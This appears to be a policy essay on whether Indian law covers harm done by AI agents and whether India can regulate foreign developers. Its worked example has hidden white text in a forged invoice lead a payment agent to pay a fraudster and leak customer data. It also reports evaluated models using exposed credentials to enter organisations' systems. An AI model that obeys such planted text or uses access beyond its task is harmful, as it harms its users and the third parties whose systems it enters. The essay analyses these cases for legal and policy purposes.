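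Calvin Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, also rejects the idea that these systems are malicious or have their own agendas. But he thinks it is a "really bad idea" to let software carry out a language model's plans by itself, because the model's output is unpredictable. Vineet Moroney of the technology firm Xoriant says companies can contain errors more easily in processes where a given input has only one correct output. By that reasoning, agents are suited to matching invoices to deliveries but not to negotiating with suppliers.

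India has already started using agents in payments. In October 2025 the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, announced a pilot with OpenAI and the payments firm Razorpay that let customers shop and pay inside ChatGPT. UPI's Reserve Pay feature also lets a customer set aside a fixed sum for a particular merchant. An agent confined to that sum has both a spending limit and a narrow permission, and the customer does not have to approve each purchase.

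For purchases like these, the enthusiasts are largely right. If an agent can lose at most ₹2,000 at one grocer, customers would give up more in convenience by waiting for a perfect test or a new statute than they would save in losses. Safeguards can even speed up adoption, as Chatterjee argued. The Infosys survey found that companies were holding back partly because they lacked governance and accountability, although Infosys sells the services that would help them.

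The argument gets weaker as the possible harm becomes harder to limit. The Australian agent had a routine task and no need to spend money, but it still opened files it should not have. A hospital that gives an agent access to patients' records can't limit the loss of privacy in advance the way setting aside ₹2,000 limits spending. It needs most of the safeguards in the table before it starts, and could reasonably wait until it has them.

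## Whether existing Indian law covers harm done by an AI agent

Opponents of a dedicated AI law think Indian courts and regulators can already decide who should bear the loss when safeguards fail and an AI agent causes harm. Supporters think too many victims would get nothing under existing law. The following example shows where each side is right.

Suppose a furniture maker in Pune buys a payment agent from an Indian start-up, which built it on an American company's frontier model. In December 2026 a fraudster emails the furniture maker an invoice forged to look like its timber supplier's. White text on the white page, which a person would not notice, tells the agent to pay ₹40 lakh (₹4 million) into a new account and attach the customer list. The agent obeys, and the fraudster receives the money and the names, addresses and bank details of 3,000 customers.

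Nobody at the furniture maker, the start-up or the American developer wanted this to happen. Liability would probably fall as follows:

| Who might answer | Under which law | For what | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster | IT Act, sections 43 and 66 | Dishonestly accessing a computer without permission | Compensation; up to three years in prison, a fine of up to ₹500,000, or both |
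| The furniture maker | IT Act, section 43A | Negligent protection of bank details | Compensation, with no fixed maximum |
| The furniture maker, from May 2027 | Data-protection act | Poor safeguards; failing to report the breach | Penalties of up to ₹2.5 billion and ₹2 billion |
| The furniture maker | Consumer Protection Act | Disclosing what customers told it in confidence | Compensation, sometimes with punitive damages |
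| The start-up | Contract Act | Breaking its promises to the furniture maker | Damages, up to any limit in the contract |
| The bank | RBI rules | A payment that its customer did not authorise | A refund |

The developer is missing from the table because none of these laws gives the victims an easy claim against it.

### The Information Technology Act

Under section 43 of *The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), victims can claim compensation from a person who accesses a computer or copies its data without the owner's permission. The act defines "access" to include instructing or communicating with a computer, which the fraudster did through the hidden text without ever logging in. *Section 66 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) makes the same conduct a crime when the person acts "dishonestly or fraudulently". Both words require intent, which the fraudster plainly had.

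The ordinary law on cheating fits less well, because it requires the criminal to deceive a person, and here only software read the hidden text. English law had a similar problem until the Fraud Act 2006 dealt with it. An Indian prosecutor could argue that the fraudster deceived the company through its software. Section 66 makes that argument unnecessary, but finding the fraudster would be much harder than choosing an offence to charge.

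The customers would have a better chance against the furniture maker. Section 43A makes a company pay compensation if it is negligent in protecting sensitive personal data and that causes someone to lose money. Bank details count as sensitive under the government's 2011 rules, but names and addresses do not. The customers would have to prove both negligence and an actual loss, such as money missing from their accounts. They would have a decent case, because hidden instructions were a well-known trick by 2026 and a rule that a person must approve every new payee would probably have stopped this one.

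Another section punishes companies that disclose customers' information in breach of contract. Trilegal's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2023* (2023) gives the maximum penalty as ₹2.5 million. The section applies only if the company meant to cause a wrongful loss or gain, or knew that one was likely, and neither was true of the furniture maker.

Safe harbour, the act's protection for intermediaries, would help the email provider that carried the forged invoice, as long as it met the usual conditions. It should not help the start-up, because its agent chose the recipient and wrote the payment instruction instead of passing on somebody else's message. However, losing safe harbour does not in itself make a company liable, so the furniture maker would still need a separate legal ground for suing the start-up.

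### The Digital Personal Data Protection Act

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 suits the case better, but little of it is in force beyond its definitions and the provisions setting up a Data Protection Board. The main duties on companies begin in May 2027, so they would not apply to the furniture maker if the fraud happened in December 2026.

After that date, the furniture maker would have to take reasonable security precautions and tell the board and the affected customers about a breach. It could not shift responsibility to the start-up, because a company that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for what its contractors do with it. The act counts accidental disclosure as a breach, so the board would not need to find that anyone intended harm. The maximum penalties would ruin most small firms, but the board has to keep each penalty proportionate.

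The penalties go to the government, and the act gives the customers no compensation. When the act's main duties begin in May 2027, the furniture maker will face far larger penalties, but its customers will lose their clearest route to compensation, because the act repeals section 43A of the IT Act on the same day. This weakens the argument that existing law protects victims well enough. The ministry could not fix the problem by issuing rules, because rules can't bring back a section that Parliament has repealed.

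### The Consumer Protection Act

The Consumer Protection Act 2019 will then matter more to the customers. Under the Act, disclosing personal information that a consumer gave in confidence is an unfair trade practice unless a law allows it. The furniture maker could reply that its agent was tricked, but the provision does not mention intent. A consumer commission can order compensation, and a company officer who ignores the order risks up to three years in prison.

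The furniture maker could not use the act against the start-up, because the act generally excludes people who buy for a commercial purpose.

The act's chapter on product liability lets a victim sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it, but a claim over money lost by an online agent would probably fail on two grounds. The definition of a product covers articles and substances in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", and the definition of harm leaves out economic loss. If the agent had instead controlled an electric saw and injured a visitor, the claim against the saw's manufacturer would be much stronger.

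### Contract law, and agents that are not persons

Section 182 of the Indian Contract Act 1872 defines an agent as "a person employed to do any act for another". In Indian statutes "person" includes companies, but no statute extends it to software. An AI agent is therefore not legally an agent. It cannot owe its owner a duty of care, and nobody can sue it.

This does not let the furniture maker disown the payment. Section 11 of the IT Act attributes an electronic message to the sender if it came from a system programmed on the sender's behalf "to operate automatically". A court would probably find that the furniture maker had set the system to work and must accept what it sent, though a lawyer could object that developers train a language model rather than program it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024 when it made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong advice to a passenger,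 rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible.

The timber supplier can also still demand payment, because paying a fraudster does not settle a debt to somebody else. If the forged invoice copied a real one, the furniture maker will have paid ₹8 million for ₹4 million worth of timber.

The furniture maker's best chance of recovering some of its loss is its contract with the start-up. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability. If this one capped it at a year's fees, ₹300,000, the furniture maker would recover at most 7.5% of its loss. The start-up may have accepted a similar limit in its contract with the company that trained the model, in which case that company would bear very little of the loss.

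### The RBI's rules on customer liability

In a July 2017 circular, the RBI set rules on bank customers' liability for unauthorised electronic transactions. The customer pays nothing if the bank was at fault, or if the fault lay elsewhere in the system and the customer reported the transaction within three working days. A customer who caused the loss through negligence, such as sharing a password, bears all of it until they tell the bank.

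The furniture maker would probably get nothing back. It had given the agent its payment credentials, and the bank received a valid instruction. The bank would argue that its customer authorised the payment or, if that failed, that it was negligent to give credentials to an agent that was easily deceived. The furniture maker would have a much stronger claim if the bank had supplied the agent. In February 2026 the RBI announced a review of the rules and a plan to pay victims of small frauds up to ₹25,000, far less than the ₹4 million at issue here.

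Existing law therefore resolves most of the case. The fraudster has committed a crime and the customers can claim for their losses, but the furniture maker bears nearly all of the ₹4 million. This is harsh but not absurd, because the company chose to let software pay strangers without human approval.

### The duty to report

Indian law is much clearer about who has to report the fraud than about who has to pay for it. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require companies, data centres, online intermediaries and government bodies to report listed cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them or hearing about them. This fraud fits at least four of the 20 listed types: unauthorised access, data breaches, incidents affecting digital payments, and malicious or suspicious activity affecting AI systems. The furniture maker must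 also keep its computer logs in India for 180 days and hand them over with the report.

A company that fails to comply risks a fine, up to a year in prison for those responsible, or both. Parliament raised the maximum fine to ₹10 million in 2023, according to Trilegal, although the online legal guide Nyaykosh's *The Information Technology Act, 2000* still lists the old limit of ₹100,000. The higher limit appears to still apply, because TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* does not list the IT Act among the dozens of acts whose penalties Parliament softened in 2026.

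Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that CERT-In gives each report a tracking number, analyses the incident and advises on containment and recovery. This will not bring back the ₹4 million. The furniture maker's only hope of freezing the money is to call its bank and the national cybercrime helpline within minutes.

In November 2026 the RBI separately told non-bank payment operators to notify it of such incidents within six hours too, according to Business Standard's *RBI's 6-hour reporting rule could help curb cyber threats, frauds* (2026). This partly fills the gap left by the RBI's guidance on model risk, which did not list payment operators.

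### What the ministry promised to tighten

On 21 September 2026, reporters asked the IT ministry whether it would change the reporting rules after the summer's incidents, in which AI agents went beyond their tasks. Officials replied that the category of cyber incidents already includes "an incident of this nature" and that a duty to report exists. They said they were already working to tighten the "norms, timeframe and content of the reporting", according to Business Standard.

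They were right about the text of the directions, which do not distinguish between incidents caused by humans and those caused by machines. But a notice of 15 October in CERT-In's *Advisories* shows that the duty had achieved little. Several AI developers had told CERT-In that, during research and evaluation, their models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations. The models had used exposed credentials to read business records, including personal data, and none of the organisations had noticed.

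The six-hour deadline runs from when a company notices an incident or hears of it, so it never starts for a victim that does neither. The developers knew about the incidents, but CERT-In described their disclosures as voluntary. The directions do not clearly require a company to report an intrusion by its own agent into somebody else's computer. The underlying rule, which Argus Partners quote, refers to those "affected by" an incident, and that naturally means the victims. The duty to report therefore missed the developers, who had the best information.

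CERT-In's November guidelines for AI security audits require organisations to report all AI-related security incidents within six hours, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). The six-hour limit and the 180-day period for keeping logs are unchanged from 2022. The guidelines add that companies should be able to trace an AI system's training data, prompts and settings, and should classify each system by factors including how much it decides by itself and whether the affected data could be recovered. In the furniture maker's case, an investigator could find the white text from a record of what the agent had read.

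It is unclear whether these guidelines are the tightening the officials had in mind. They state no legal basis or penalty, so they are a weak substitute for amending the directions. A shorter deadline might not achieve much anyway. In one criminal campaign that CERT-In described in October, AI tools had cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. A report that arrives after six hours will often be too late to help the first victim, though it can still warn the next one.

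### When nobody meant any harm

Suppose instead that no fraudster is involved. The agent is looking for a missing invoice, finds the timber supplier's password in an old email, and uses it to read the supplier's accounts. This resembles the intrusions that developers disclosed to CERT-In. Section 66 would not apply, because nobody acted dishonestly. Section 43 mostly does not require intent, but it does require that a "person" accessed the computer. The supplier would have to persuade the officer who hears such claims that the furniture maker accessed it through its agent.

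People who trust existing law can argue that this gap is small. The law generally handles accidents through compensation, and the police do not arrest a factory owner whenever a machine breaks. Indian courts can also be bold. After a gas leak in Delhi in 1985, the Supreme Court held that a company engaged in a hazardous activity must compensate everyone it harms, even if it took every reasonable care. A judge might one day apply this rule to an agent built for hacking, but would be unlikely to apply it to one that pays for timber.

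Compensation arguably does too little about recklessness. A company might know that its agent keeps breaking into other firms' systems and run it anyway because the work gets done. A prosecutor would struggle to prove dishonesty, because the company doesn't want the damage. The ministry could not create a crime of recklessness by issuing rules, because rules can only fill in the details of an act. Parliament could create one by changing a few words of section 66 of the IT Act. The *Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* (2009) made much larger changes, reworking the IT Act's sections on offences, data and intermediaries. This gap is a reason to amend the law, but a weak reason to write a separate one for AI.

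### The developer's share of the blame

The American developer might deserve some of the blame for the lost ₹4 million if its tests had shown that the model often followed instructions in hidden text and it released the model without a warning. But if it had warned customers never to let the model pay a new account without human approval, the start-up and the furniture maker would deserve most of the blame.

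The furniture maker has no contract with the developer and is not a consumer. It could sue for negligence under the general law, but courts are wary of such claims when the only loss is money. It would also have to show what the developer did wrong, and most of the evidence for that is in the developer's files.

Regulators can act on this without Parliament. The RBI already expects banks to demand technical documents and audit rights from their AI suppliers, and other regulators could expect the same of companies in their industries. That would not help companies without a sector regulator, such as a furniture maker.

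Parliament could also amend the Consumer Protection Act to treat software as a product, as the European Union's new product liability rules will from 9 December 2026. But the European rules compensate individuals rather than companies, and do not cover purely financial losses. Copying them would help a customer injured by a faulty medical app, but not the furniture maker.

A dedicated AI law could let any victim claim compensation from a developer without having a contract with it, and could make the developer hand over its test results when the claim is plausible. The duty to hand over evidence is probably more valuable, because without it a court cannot tell a careless developer from one whose customers ignored its warnings. Parliament could in theory add this to one of its older acts, but it doesn't obviously belong in any of them.

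### Near misses

Suppose the accountant notices the unfamiliar account number and cancels the payment in time. The furniture maker has lost nothing, but it now knows that its agent follows instructions from strangers, and the start-up's other customers would want to know this too.

The law may not require a company to tell anyone that its AI agent received a forged invoice if the company lost no money. Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours* notes that the official definition of a cyber incident covers "any real or suspected adverse event", and CERT-In's list includes targeted probing of critical systems even when the probe fails. The forged invoice might count as suspicious activity affecting an AI system. But a company that lost nothing and is short of time will easily persuade itself that it has nothing to report.

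CERT-In could close this gap quickly by issuing a direction under the IT Act that adds any attempt to take control of an AI agent, successful or not, to the list of incidents companies must report. The bigger problem would be the number of reports. CERT-In recorded about 2.4 million cyber incidents in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure, according to Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026). That is more than 6,600 a day. Near misses would add many more, so CERT-In would have to require companies to report only serious ones, such as those involving large payments or a fault that other users are likely to share.

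Supporters of a statute have one good argument here, which is that Parliament could require courts and other regulators to ignore what a company admits when it reports a near miss. CERT-In cannot promise that. Companies report near misses more readily if nobody can use the report against them, and aviation authorities have long offered pilots some protection for this reason.

### Duties before release

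The laws discussed so far apply only after something has gone wrong. None required the start-up to test whether its agent obeyed hidden text before selling it to a furniture maker. If the buyer had been a bank, the RBI's guidance on model risk would have called for independent testing.

The government has some ways to impose such duties without a new statute. CERT-In's *OEM and Technology Providers Guidelines*, for hardware and software makers, respond directly to the misuse of AI models, though CERT-In calls them "guidelines / recommendations". MeitY's proposed rule on following its advisories may soon take effect, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). That rule would not help, because a start-up that sells a payment agent is not acting as an intermediary.

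The Bureau of Indian Standards Act 2016 is a more promising route, and the debate has mostly overlooked it. It lets the government require goods, systems and services to meet an official standard. The government could arguably ban the sale in India of any payment agent that has not passed a standard test with a thousand forged invoices.

This would work for narrow dangers that a laboratory can reproduce, but it would work badly for a frontier model that might do something nobody has thought to test, because there would be no standard for it to meet. It also applies only to products on sale, which leaves out models still under evaluation. The strongest argument for a dedicated law is that none of these acts clearly gives the government the power to demand access to an unreleased model or to stop a developer from running a dangerous experiment.

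### What would settle the question

A court ruling would do the most to clarify the uncertain wording in the existing acts. Judges could decide whether hidden text counts as unauthorised access, whether an agent's intrusion counts as its user's, and whether a company is negligent if it lets an agent pay new accounts unsupervised. The case for a new statute would be considerably weaker if High Courts answered yes to all three questions and victims recovered their losses, and much stronger if the courts dismissed claims because no "person" had accessed a computer. Decisions by the officers who hear claims under the IT Act would offer useful guidance, but they don't bind the courts.

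Litigation takes years, however, and businesses rarely sue just to clarify the law. Data from incident reports could come sooner. CERT-In's October notice distinguishes agents that criminals used from agents that exceeded their tasks without a criminal's involvement, but it does not give the number of incidents of each kind. If nearly all the harm comes from criminals, section 66 covers most of it and India mainly needs better policing. If a large share comes from agents that nobody told to do wrong, the gaps in the law matter much more. Data on how often victims recovered their money, and from whom, would also be useful.

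India's published totals combine all kinds of cyber incident, so no one can use them to answer these questions. In *AI Incident Reporting*, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras proposes a national database of AI incidents, with a standard form and common categories of risk and harm. If the form also recorded whether a human intended the harm and who paid for it, Parliament would learn more from a year or two of reports than from further speeches.

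The figures would still be misleading if they came only from victims, because none of the organisations in the developers' disclosures had noticed the intrusion. Without a new act, CERT-In could start by amending its directions to make companies report whatever their own agents do to other people's systems.

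## Whether an Indian law could bind AI built abroad

Parliament could let the furniture maker in Pune sue the American developer, but it could not make the developer pay. The most capable models that Indians use come from the United States and China. Those two countries control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). An AI law that could be enforced only against Indian developers would not cover most of the technology behind the September warnings.

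### What Indian statutes claim beyond the border

On paper, Section 75 of the IT Act already applies to anyone of any nationality whose conduct abroad involves a computer in India. This would cover the foreign developers whose models entered Indian organisations' live systems during testing, even if those developers had never sold anything in India. A claimant would still have to show that a "person" had accessed the computer.

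The data-protection act is narrower. From May 2027 it will apply to foreign companies that process personal data to offer goods or services to people in India. It would not cover a laboratory that collects Indians' data to train a model but offers nothing in India.

Enforcement depends on what a foreign company has in India. If an American developer ignored an Indian fine, the authorities could freeze its Indian bank accounts, summon its local managers or block its service. If it had no money, staff or customers in India, the authorities would need help from an American court, and American courts generally refuse to collect other countries' fines. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

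The largest developers have a presence in India. Anthropic announced a Bengaluru office in February, and OpenAI has one in Delhi. But a local subsidiary may own little more than desks and laptops, so seizing its assets would not hurt the parent company much.

India's rules for large social media platforms reach foreign companies by requiring any platform with more than 5 million registered Indian users to employ a compliance officer who lives in India and can be personally liable. That gives American platforms a strong reason to meet the three-hour takedown deadline. An AI law could copy the requirement, though it is rather unpleasant, because an employee in Delhi may go to court over a decision that only managers in San Francisco can change. The European Union's AI Act has a milder requirement, that foreign developers of general-purpose models appoint a representative in the EU.

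India has made a large American company change its products before. In October 2022 the Competition Commission fined Google about ₹13.4 billion over its contracts with Android phone makers and ordered it to change those contracts. After the Supreme Court declined to suspend the order in January 2023, Google said that phone makers could license its apps individually for devices sold in India, but it did not extend the offer to the rest of the world.

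### VPN providers and rickshaw apps

Krishnan gave two less encouraging examples on 3 July 2026, when he also said that India might need a new law. One was virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's internet connection and route it through a computer elsewhere, often in another country. He said that India has a system for registering VPN providers, but that many do not register and "offer services from elsewhere". Rakesh Kumar reports that Krishnan wanted both technical and legal solutions.

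India has faced this problem since April 2022, when CERT-In directed VPN providers to keep their customers' names, addresses and other details for five years. CERT-In said the rule applied to any provider serving Indian users, wherever it was based. Several large providers, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, responded by removing their servers from India. Indians could still use these services through servers abroad, which were beyond the government's reach, and the government did not get the records.

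The other example was three Chinese apps, BAT-BMS, Lossigy and Epoch-i-ion, which people had misused to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. Viral videos showed e-rickshaws being stopped through a shutdown feature in BAT-BMS. The government asked Google and Apple, which both have a great deal to lose in India, to remove the apps from their stores, so it did not have to find the developers in China.

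This approach is quick and needs no cooperation from the developer. But removing an app from a store does not delete it from phones that already have it, and Android users can install apps from elsewhere. The batteries presumably still respond to the shutdown command too, unless someone has fixed them.

Both examples apply fairly directly to AI. The government could ask Google and Apple to remove a chatbot's app and order internet providers to block its website. A determined user could reach the website through a VPN, but most people wouldn't bother, and a bank or hospital could not openly run its business that way. So blocking would work well against ordinary commercial use but would do little to stop criminals.

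The government used this power in June 2020 to block 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, which had one of its largest audiences in India. But the IT Act allows it to block a service only on grounds such as national security and public order. A developer's refusal to hand over safety tests would not obviously qualify, so a new statute would have to add that ground.

### Why downloadable models are harder to reach

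A hosted model stays on its developer's computers, and users in India send requests to it over the internet. The developer can therefore close a criminal's account, correct a fault for every customer at once or withdraw the model. India can press the developer to do these things, and can block the connection if the developer refuses.

Other developers, such as China's DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without contacting the developer. A model with 600 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 13 hours to download over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second. If the government later blocked the download page, existing copies would keep working. The developer could not recall them either, and users could retrain them to remove their safeguards.

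India still has some control over such models because large ones need expensive hardware. A criminal could not run the model in this example on a laptop and would have to rent suitable computers from a cloud company. The government could require Indian cloud companies to verify the identity of large customers and act on reports of misuse. This would not stop someone from renting computers abroad, and it would become less useful as small models improve.

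Downloadable models also have an advantage for India, because nobody abroad can switch off a model running on an Indian hospital's own computers. At New Delhi's AI summit in February, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued that every government and hospital needs control of the "turn-on and turn-off button". Krishnan went to Washington in June because he feared that somebody else might switch off the AI that India uses. However, a hospital running its own model would need staff who could repair it, since nobody abroad could do so remotely.

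### What India could use as pressure

| Means of pressure | What it could achieve | What it could not achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Indian customers | Test results, a local representative, better performance in Indian languages | A halt to training abroad |
| Public procurement | Audit rights and safety tests, without a new law | Changes to products that the government does not buy |
| Access to personal data | Limits on what companies collect and send abroad | Removal of what existing models have already learned |
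| Support for data centres | Inspections and safety conditions at sites in India | Control over computers elsewhere |
| Rules on local deployers | Safer use of any model, including downloaded ones | Access to a laboratory's unreleased models |

Market size is the most obvious of these. India had become Anthropic's second-largest market by February. But a large number of users may bring in little money. OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT subscription in India for less than $5 a month and later made it free for a year, according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons*. Even 10 million subscribers at $5 a month would bring in only $600 million a year.

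Whether a foreign developer complies with an Indian demand depends on how much the demand costs compared with the profit from staying. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $200 million a year in India. It would probably spend $10 million on extra tests to keep that business, but it would not delay a worldwide release if the delay cost $2 billion. Large fines have the same limit. If the developer's worldwide turnover were $40 billion, a European-style fine of 3% would come to $1.2 billion, or six years of its Indian profits, and it might leave instead of paying. India can much more easily make such a company change what it sells to Indians than make it change its research.

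Companies sometimes withhold products from a market. In 2024 Meta did not release its new image-processing Llama models in the European Union, citing uncertainty about the rules. India's threat to exclude a developer is also less believable while Krishnan is asking Washington to guarantee that India won't be cut off.

Procurement is easier to use, because the government can put safety terms in its contracts immediately. It can also refuse to use a product. In January 2025 Sitharaman's finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices. But a developer may choose to lose one contract rather than accept terms that every other government would then request.

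India's data and computing capacity could make a law easier to enforce against foreign AI companies in future. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) report in *For People, Planet, and Progress* that India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data-centre capacity. They expect that capacity to grow from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030. Google has announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Tata Consultancy Services plans a one-gigawatt data centre with OpenAI. Data centres are harder to move abroad than the servers a VPN provider moved to Singapore, so these investments would give Indian regulators facilities to inspect and, if necessary, shut down.

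The government has so far used this opportunity to attract investment rather than to set safety conditions. Its 2026–27 budget gave a long tax holiday to cloud providers that use Indian infrastructure. The government could have limited the tax holiday to data centres whose customers report serious AI incidents, and it could still attach that condition to new benefits such as land or power. If the condition were too demanding, companies would build elsewhere.

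India's share of the world's data also gives it less leverage than it might seem. Much of that data is probably video and private messages, and developers have already trained on a great deal of what Indians have published. *For People, Planet, and Progress* recommends seeking a different kind of leverage by finding bottlenecks in the supply chain for computing hardware and building Indian industry there, for example in packaging and testing processors. That could make other countries depend on India, but it would take years.

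Rules for companies that deploy AI in India are the most reliable option, because an Indian bank, for example, cannot avoid regulation by the Reserve Bank of India by moving to Singapore. The rules also work regardless of where the model was built or whether it was downloaded. But they make Indian companies liable for faults that only a foreign developer can correct.

### Washington's objections, and Pax Silica

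The American government is unlikely to help India regulate American companies. At the February summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged countries to adopt American technology and build their own capabilities on top of it. According to Singh and colleagues, the United States strongly opposed any mechanism for global governance in its official statement, preferring a mix of regulation and voluntary measures under national policy. Strictly, this objection to global governance leaves room for an Indian law.

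India has sometimes given way when the United States objected to its rules. It used to charge a 6% levy on online advertising sold by foreign companies, which American officials had long considered discriminatory. The government abolished the levy from April 2025, during trade talks with the United States. Sitharaman, the minister who gave up the levy, said in September 2026 that technology companies must pay tax where they earn their profits. An AI law that fell mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic could meet similar pressure.

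India has also moved closer to the United States on AI by joining Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative that the State Department launched in December 2025. India signed the initiative's declaration in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026). Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel had already joined. Joseph reports in *India joins Pax Silica Initiative at India AI Impact Summit 2026* that Krishnan was among the signatories, and that India and the United States also issued a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership".

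Membership in Pax Silica could help India get chips and models, and an expert quoted by Arab News thought it would let Delhi help shape the global AI order. India needs the chips because it was aiming for 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, and the leading designs are American. But that dependence also makes it risky for India to quarrel with Washington. NTD's *India Joins Pax Silica to Challenge China's Technology Sector* (2026) reports that officials linked the move to "pro-business approaches to AI regulation", which does not sound like support for strict duties on developers.

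In July, Krishnan said that India had exchanged notes with the European Union and Pax Silica on what AI regulation could look like. He also had a good reply to American objections, since the United States had begun to regulate access to some frontier models. If American officials examine a model before they allow its release, India could ask for the results. The United States would give up much less by sharing them than by accepting an Indian veto.

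### The search for shared principles

On 23 October Vaishnaw urged the countries with the world's top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, according to EconoTimes. He probably meant to include India, which a Stanford University index had ranked third, behind the United States and China. However, the index counts things like skilled workers as well as advanced models, and officials in his ministry had said a month earlier that India was not at the frontier.

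Shared principles could be useful even without a treaty. If several countries accepted the same test for whether an agent obeys hidden instructions, a developer could run it once and send the results to all of them. India could then demand the test without asking for anything unusual. But Vaishnaw is not reported to have said what the principles should contain, or what would happen to a developer that didn't meet them.

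India's record at the AI summits shows how hard it is to get both wide agreement and strict commitments. Singh and colleagues counted how often each declaration mentioned AI safety.

| Summit | References to AI safety | India's part |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | Joined the ministers' statement but not the leaders' declaration |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | Co-chaired and signed |
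| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | Hosted and signed |

The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, but both signed in New Delhi, as did China and Russia. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries that endorsed the text. They treat this as a success for Indian diplomacy, and it was, but the declaration was voluntary and referred to "secure and trusted" AI instead of safety.

Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, also voluntarily committed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultures. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the language commitment clear but non-binding, and credit it to years of research and advocacy. Such testing could do real good, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu.

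Neither commitment deals with dangerous capabilities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed loss of control urgently in the corridors, but it "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful, and thought any commitments might start a process that leads to binding agreements.

Government safety institutes offer a more technical route. Ten members, not including India, founded an international network of these institutes in 2024. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports that the network, which Britain coordinates, has since dropped "safety" from its name to focus on measurement and evaluation. Joining the network or working closely with it would let India learn from better-equipped testers. Vaishnaw calls India's own institute a virtual network of institutions, according to Zee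 Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. This structure brings in expertise cheaply, but it might be awkward when a foreign laboratory wants to know who will keep its unreleased model secure.

In July, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that India remained committed to safe and trustworthy AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). The next summit in the series is due in Switzerland in 2027. Singh and colleagues suggest using it to discuss an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, that would audit models independently for the whole world. They think the leading AI countries have little interest in a watchdog with powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

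### Can India change what developers do?

The best case that an Indian law could bind AI built abroad starts with Europe's example. In his October column in Business Standard, Ajay Kumar argued that the size of the European market encourages developers around the world to take its AI rules into account. India has three times as many people, and Kumar thought its success with digital infrastructure gave it further weight. If India, Europe and a few other large markets required the same tests, developers would find it very expensive to leave them all, and one set of tests would meet every market's requirements. Developers also often find it cheaper to correct a fault in every copy of a model than to maintain a separate Indian version.

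But Europe's customers are richer, and Google's response to the Android order shows that a company can confine its concessions to India. The developers' commitments in New Delhi were also easy to make. They are evidence that India can get information and better language testing, but they give little indication of whether it could get a developer to delay a profitable model.

The best argument for regulating only the use of AI within India is that India can enforce such rules. Its regulators can inspect Indian hospitals and punish Indian companies without foreign cooperation. The rules would cover downloaded models as well as hosted ones, and would address the consequences of adoption, which analysts told CNA were India's more immediate concern. If India claimed broad authority over foreign laboratories and then failed to enforce it, companies might learn to ignore Indian law generally, as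 some VPN providers already do.

This argument is right about where India should start, but India could demand more of foreign developers. A statute could reasonably require any developer that sells to Indians to appoint a local representative, share its safety tests and report any intrusion by its agents into Indian computers. These requirements would cost a large developer little, and one that refused could lose its Indian sales, because India could block it. Requiring the developer's help would also be fairer to small Indian firms, which cannot investigate a frontier model themselves.

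India could not use the same method to stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model in the United States or China. The laboratory might not plan to sell the model in India, and if it expected the model to be extremely valuable, losing Indian customers would not deter it. Only the governments of the countries where the laboratories work could reliably stop the training, so India would have to persuade the American and Chinese governments to prevent the danger that alarmed Jacob Coxon.
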